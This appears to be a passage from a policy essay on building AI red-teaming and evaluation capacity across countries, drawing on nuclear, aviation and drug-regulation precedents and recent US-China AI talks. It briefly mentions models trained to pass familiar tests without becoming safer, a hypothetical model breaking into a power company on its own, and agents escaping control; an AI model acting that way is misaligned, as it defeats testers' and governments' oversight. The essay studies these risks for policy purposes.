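A course in red-teaming teaches people to attack AI systems, and some of them might do so without permission. The risk is easy to exaggerate for ordinary jailbreaks, because working examples circulate freely online and anyone can practise on an open-weight model, but it is much more serious for software exploits and biological weapons. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and methods of their tests but withhold sensitive datasets and jailbreak details. Courses could likewise teach everyone to design and grade tests but show the dangerous material only to vetted staff who need it.

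A government can misuse what its staff have learned, even if each trainee was vetted. Police who can trace traffickers through public information could trace journalists in the same way. Donors therefore have to judge the institution as well as the trainee, and a regulator or university will often be a safer choice than an intelligence service.

Emigration is a different worry, since the best trainees may leave for London or San Francisco. For a secondment, the risk to the home institute is fairly easy to work out. If a year abroad raises a tester's output by a fraction g, and p is the chance that they never return, the institute gains on average when:

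(1 − p) × (1 + g) > 1

If testers come back 50% more productive, the institute gains as long as fewer than a third stay away. The formula leaves out the year of lost work, which a team of five would notice, and any help that emigrants give their former colleagues. Training beginners is less risky for the institute because it doesn't lose an existing tester if they stay abroad. Either way, it helps to create a job at home before sending someone abroad. Training people in their home country would avoid some of the problem, though remote jobs could still draw them away from public service.

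The third objection is that donors train people to see AI as the donors do. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues that bodies like WAICO gradually normalize China's approach by training officials and setting standards. The United States is open about wanting the institutes' network to reflect its values. Anthropic has an interest in researchers being used to working with its models.

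Countries can still benefit from help given with mixed motives, especially if they accept it from several sides. Blablová points out that American rules on access to models keep changing, which makes China look like the steadier partner to some governments. She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and thinks everyone would benefit if WAICO encouraged more testing.

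The conflict of interest is sharpest when a donor's own products need testing. A recipient should ask whether its staff would be free to publish an unflattering result about the donor's models, and whether they could continue working if the donor then withdrew support. Open tools make it easier to work independently of a donor. A Tanzanian team trained on a Chinese course could download DeepSeek's models and test them with British software, without asking either government for permission.

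## What wider expertise could change in international agreements

No international agreement yet gives inspectors the right to enter a company that trains frontier models. Arguments about what more testers could do internationally therefore rely mostly on experience from other fields, where countries have checked each other's dangerous technology for decades.

### Four possible effects

If more countries had testers, they could check more credibly whether others keep their promises. Suppose 30 governments agreed that their companies would not release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. Testers from a country with no frontier developer would have the least reason to distort the result. But the rule would have to be specific enough to show when a company had broken it, the testers would need a legal right to examine the model, and someone would have to act on a bad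 result.

Countries could also accept each other's test results. If ten countries each evaluated ten developers once a year, they would carry out 100 evaluations. If each evaluation took 24 person-months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, the work would require 200 people full-time. If two countries evaluated each developer and the other eight accepted their findings, it would require 40. The eight would still need enough skill to judge those findings.

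Technical standards offer a less visible form of influence. Each member country of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one vote, but the people who bring drafts to meetings decide much of the text. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a clause on testing in several languages could end up in the law of countries that never discussed it. To get such a clause adopted, a country has to keep sending competent people to meetings while the standard is written. This commonly takes about three years for an ISO standard, and AI can change considerably in that time.

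The last effect is on bargaining with developers. A company that thinks only about money would grant early access when:

q × R > C

A developer has a financial reason to grant a country access if the revenue the country could take away, multiplied by the chance that it would, exceeds the cost of granting access, including the risk of leaks. Suppose a country is worth $100 million to a developer, access costs $20 million and there is a 10% chance that the country would block the product. The expected loss from refusing is $10 million, so the developer refuses. If three such countries act together and send one shared team, the expected loss rises to $30 million while access still costs $20 million, so the developer should agree.

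Skilled testers help on both sides of this inequality. They lower C by keeping secrets and finding flaws the developer wants to fix, and they raise q because a government's threat to block a product is more believable when it knows what it wants to test. They have little effect on R. The inequality also assumes that the developer's own government lets it agree.

### Nuclear inspectors from many countries

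The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has roughly 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They spend around 14,000 days a year in the field and cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular budget for this work is about €150 million a year.

The IAEA mostly recruits people with a technical degree and several years' experience, often from national laboratories, regulators or the nuclear industry. New inspectors take an introductory course of about three months and then work alongside experienced colleagues. The agency also runs a traineeship for young graduates from developing countries. Professional staff normally leave after about seven years, and many take what they have learned back to their own governments.

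Each country can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it. Recruiting widely makes this less damaging, because the agency can send people of other nationalities, but it can't quickly replace the barred inspectors' knowledge of the country's nuclear programme.

Inspectors also need authority. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared sites. The inspectors were competent, but their authority was mostly limited to checking what Iraq declared. A protocol giving inspectors wider access came only in 1997, and countries could choose whether to sign it.

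Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that have no close equivalent in AI. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb, and a cloth wiped across a wall can pick up traces of enriched uranium. A dangerous AI model is a file. A hash, a short number computed from that file, can show that two copies are identical, but it changes with any retraining and does not reveal what the model can do. Chips and electricity use leave physical traces that can help show how large a training run was, but not whether the resulting model can write exploits.

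AI inspectors would have few places to visit, but each visit would take far more work and time than an IAEA inspection. The earlier estimate of 120 testers for ten developers comes to 12 per developer, while the IAEA has about one inspector for every four locations.

As recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China are also exempt from full IAEA inspection and let the agency inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agreement modelled on this arrangement would be weakest in the two countries that matter most for AI.

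### Aviation audits followed by help

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. It began voluntary, confidential assessments in 1996 and made audits compulsory for its members in 1999. Auditors, many on loan from national authorities, work through several hundred standard questions. After more than two decades of audits and assistance, the average country gets a little under 70% of them right.

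Thailand paid for expert help with aviation safety within months, but took most of a decade to regain another country's trust. In 2015 ICAO found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines and published a warning. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator, hired the consulting arm of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and recertified its airlines. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but American regulators did not restore Thailand's top safety rating until April 2025.

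Thailand had a strong reason to improve because its airlines were losing business. An AI audit would need a similar consequence, but a country without frontier developers has no comparable companies to restrict. The nearest equivalent might be for other governments to stop accepting that country's test results.

Aviation also shows why a country might want its own experts even if it normally trusts someone else's. Authorities around the world had relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. European regulators later reviewed the redesigned plane themselves and cleared it about two months after the Americans did.

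### Shared data on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities in 89 countries, and around nine in ten are running. They monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network cost roughly $1 billion to build, and the organisation that runs it spends about $130 million a year.

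A data centre in Vienna processes the signals and sends them to national data centres. The treaty leaves it to governments, rather than the centre, to judge whether somebody has tested a bomb. A country without analysts can receive the data but can't do much with them, so the organisation trains national staff and supplies free software called "NDC-in-a-box". This is the closest precedent for giving new AI testing teams a tool like Inspect.

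The technical cooperation began long before the treaty. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War. The group designed a monitoring system and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments were ready to negotiate, much of the technical design was already done.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was little more than half finished when more than 20 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. A station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon two weeks later. Yet thirty years of good monitoring have not brought the treaty into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

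### Medicines regulators that rely on each other

Most of the world's medicines regulators cannot fully assess a new drug on their own. By the World Health Organization's count, only about 30% have the capacity to do their job well. Since the early 2010s the WHO has offered to share its own assessments with the others, which then aim to decide on a medicine within 90 days. Strong regulators also use other regulators' work. Since 2024 Britain has been able to approve some medicines in 60 days if a regulator it trusts has already approved them.

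Building this trust can be slow even between rich countries. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories, but they left that part of the deal largely unused. They revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed the inspectorate of every EU country and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. Both sides could then send scarce inspectors to factories elsewhere.

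A country that relies on another's safety judgments can repeat its mistakes. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up approval of thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety, although the drug was already on sale in West Germany and other countries. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but comparatively few in the United States. The toll there would have been far higher if the FDA had relied on West Germany's judgment.

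### What carries over to AI

Private ownership doesn't have to keep testers from seeing confidential data. Boeing and the drug companies are privately owned, and they hand it over because they can't sell their products without approval. Most frontier models need no such approval, so testers can't withhold it to make developers share data.

Speed is a harder problem because developers keep changing their models, whereas a seismic station can do the same job for decades and a pill's formula stays the same. If a country took 90 days to accept a foreign report on a model, the version tested might already be out of use. AI testers would probably have to approve each other's methods and staff in advance, then accept individual results almost automatically.

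Few of the hoped-for effects have yet appeared with AI:

| Effect | Seen with AI | Inferred from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | private evaluators have checked some companies' claims; nobody has checked a treaty | inspectors from many countries can enforce precise rules if they have access |
| Accepting results | governments have run joint tests, with no known commitment to rely on each other's findings | reliance saves a lot of work once regulators have spent years checking each other |
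| Shaping standards | the ten-member network of institutes has written a shared guide | long technical cooperation can prepare the ground for a treaty |
| Bargaining for access | Britain's institute got early access, then lost it for 17 days | regulators get data when they can keep a product off the market |

### The American and Chinese talks

Any agreement on frontier models needs the United States and China, and their governments have been talking about AI on and off for three years. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, describes these talks. The two presidents agreed in San Francisco in 2023 to start a dialogue, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks.

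The mood between the United States and China was poor by September. Each tended to see the other as the obstacle to a global approach, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, and China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

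Later that week in Washington, the presidents agreed to the channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

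It isn't clear whether or how the alert channel works. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the Chinese broadcaster that he understood it was already running. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

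Testers could help here without any treaty. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts and agreed ways to classify incidents. Suppose officials in Beijing hear that an American model has broken into a Chinese power company. They would have to judge quickly whether the model acted on its own, a criminal was directing it, or the report is a cover story for an American attack. Two teams that had already run exercises together would be more likely to reach the same answer.

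In November Bessent said the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

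The main AI result that Bessent announced afterwards was that both presidents agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not mention an exchange of testing methods. It does report that in the week of the summit the US Commerce Department introduced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

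The exchange on testing still seems to be only a plan. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (财新网, 2026) that the next topic worth discussing was what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Rivals reviewing each other's models

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading AI developers start cooperating without their governments, by giving each other time to check new models before release and reporting the risks to Washington and Beijing. He wanted Chinese developers to take part, according to IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026). He also suggested a call between the leading companies every few weeks, with government intervention as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

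Musk gave more detail in September. Each company would let its rivals query an unreleased model and run their own safety tests on it, as 李 describes in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Musk argued that developers stop noticing their own mistakes and can train a model to pass familiar tests without making it safer. The companies would audit logs of testers' queries to deter theft. He compared the plan to Hollywood's film ratings, which the industry set up to keep the government out.

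Rivals have scarce skills and different tests, and they have strong reason to search thoroughly for flaws, but they also have reason to exaggerate what they find. The log audits might not settle worries about distillation, because a thorough safety test can look like an attempt to copy a model. For example, the ten-language study by Zhang and colleagues collected 31,500 answers from each combination of model and settings. If a rival collected that many, an auditor would have to decide whether all of them were for safety testing.

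American developers have managed a modest version of this. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. *AISN #82* reports that in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Since two companies in the same city have trouble arranging tests of products that anyone can buy, a swap of unreleased models across the Pacific seems a long way off.

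By early December, no American or Chinese developer had announced such a swap. Some people had told Curi that competition made it unlikely. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that experts doubted the September summit would produce a sweeping AI deal. The American companies later invited evaluators such as METR and Apollo into their offices instead.

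### Testers both sides could trust

Western testers can download several of the best Chinese models and examine them without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese testers have much less legitimate access even to released American models. Mutual review would therefore be a bigger concession for American companies than for Chinese ones, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights.

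Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to trust the other's testers alone. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials argued for the dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing a good reason to keep American testers away from its best models.

Britain has the strongest government team, but China may see Britain as a close American intelligence ally whose testing Washington can interrupt. Singapore looks more promising as a judge of disputes between the United States and China. Its first red-teaming challenge included experts from China and tested American models, though only for everyday bias. To judge such disputes, Singapore would need much more expertise in cyberattacks and biology.

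Mixed teams of American, Chinese and third-country specialists could also agree on a test in advance and run it on a sealed computer that reveals only whether the model passed. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on similar equipment for nuclear warheads, meant to confirm facts about the material inside without showing inspectors any secrets. They built working prototypes, but the two governments never put the system into regular use.

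An AI version would be easier in one respect, since both sides could read every line of an open testing tool. But a pass would be weaker evidence, because testers need to push a model in unexpected ways to find out what it can do, and a fixed test lets the developer prepare. The first joint exercises should probably use open-weight models and concern risks that neither government wants, such as agents that escape control. Even if the results embarrassed neither side, the exercises would show whether the teams could agree on a method.

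### Many testers or a few trusted institutes

One view is that more testers would change little, because access and political will are lacking. AISI's loss of early access supports this view, as does the test-ban treaty, which still isn't in force despite excellent monitoring. If the United States and China do not want inspections, training people in 50 other countries will not make them agree.

Political will can change in weeks, as it did when the White House reversed its decision on AISI, but training experts takes longer. Scientists began work on test-ban monitoring in 1976 and had no prospect of a treaty for most of the next twenty years. If a serious AI accident made governments want inspections next spring, they would have to rely on the testers available then. This justifies training people early, but it doesn't establish how many countries they should come from.

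A second view is that a few institutes trusted by everyone would do better than dozens of small ones. The case for pooling scarce specialists and protecting secrets also applies internationally, and most drug regulators already save time by relying on a handful of others. However, no existing institute is trusted by both the US and Chinese governments.

The IAEA's example suggests that governments can have both a central inspectorate and expertise spread across many countries. Its inspectors come from about 80 countries, and it can recruit them only because those countries have nuclear specialists. A central AI inspectorate would similarly need people from outside the United States, Britain and China. It could start with 60 testers, half the central estimate for two evaluators at ten developers, if 20 countries each supplied three.

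Others want broad participation for its own sake. People in Kenya or Brazil will live with the effects of frontier models, so they have a claim to help decide which risks matter, even if their testers never find a flaw that testers in London missed. Countries also resent rules that others wrote and do not follow themselves. Non-nuclear states have made this complaint about the nuclear powers for half a century. Countries may be slower to sign or enforce an AI agreement if all the inspectors come from a few rich countries.

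Countries can take part in an agreement without each running every test or being able to block decisions. The test-ban treaty can't take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it, and some still haven't. A workable AI agreement might let all members vote on which risks to test, leave the most sensitive tests to a small international staff, and give each member enough detail to challenge the results. To make such challenges, each country would need a few people who could spot a bad test, as Kelsey spotted a bad drug application.
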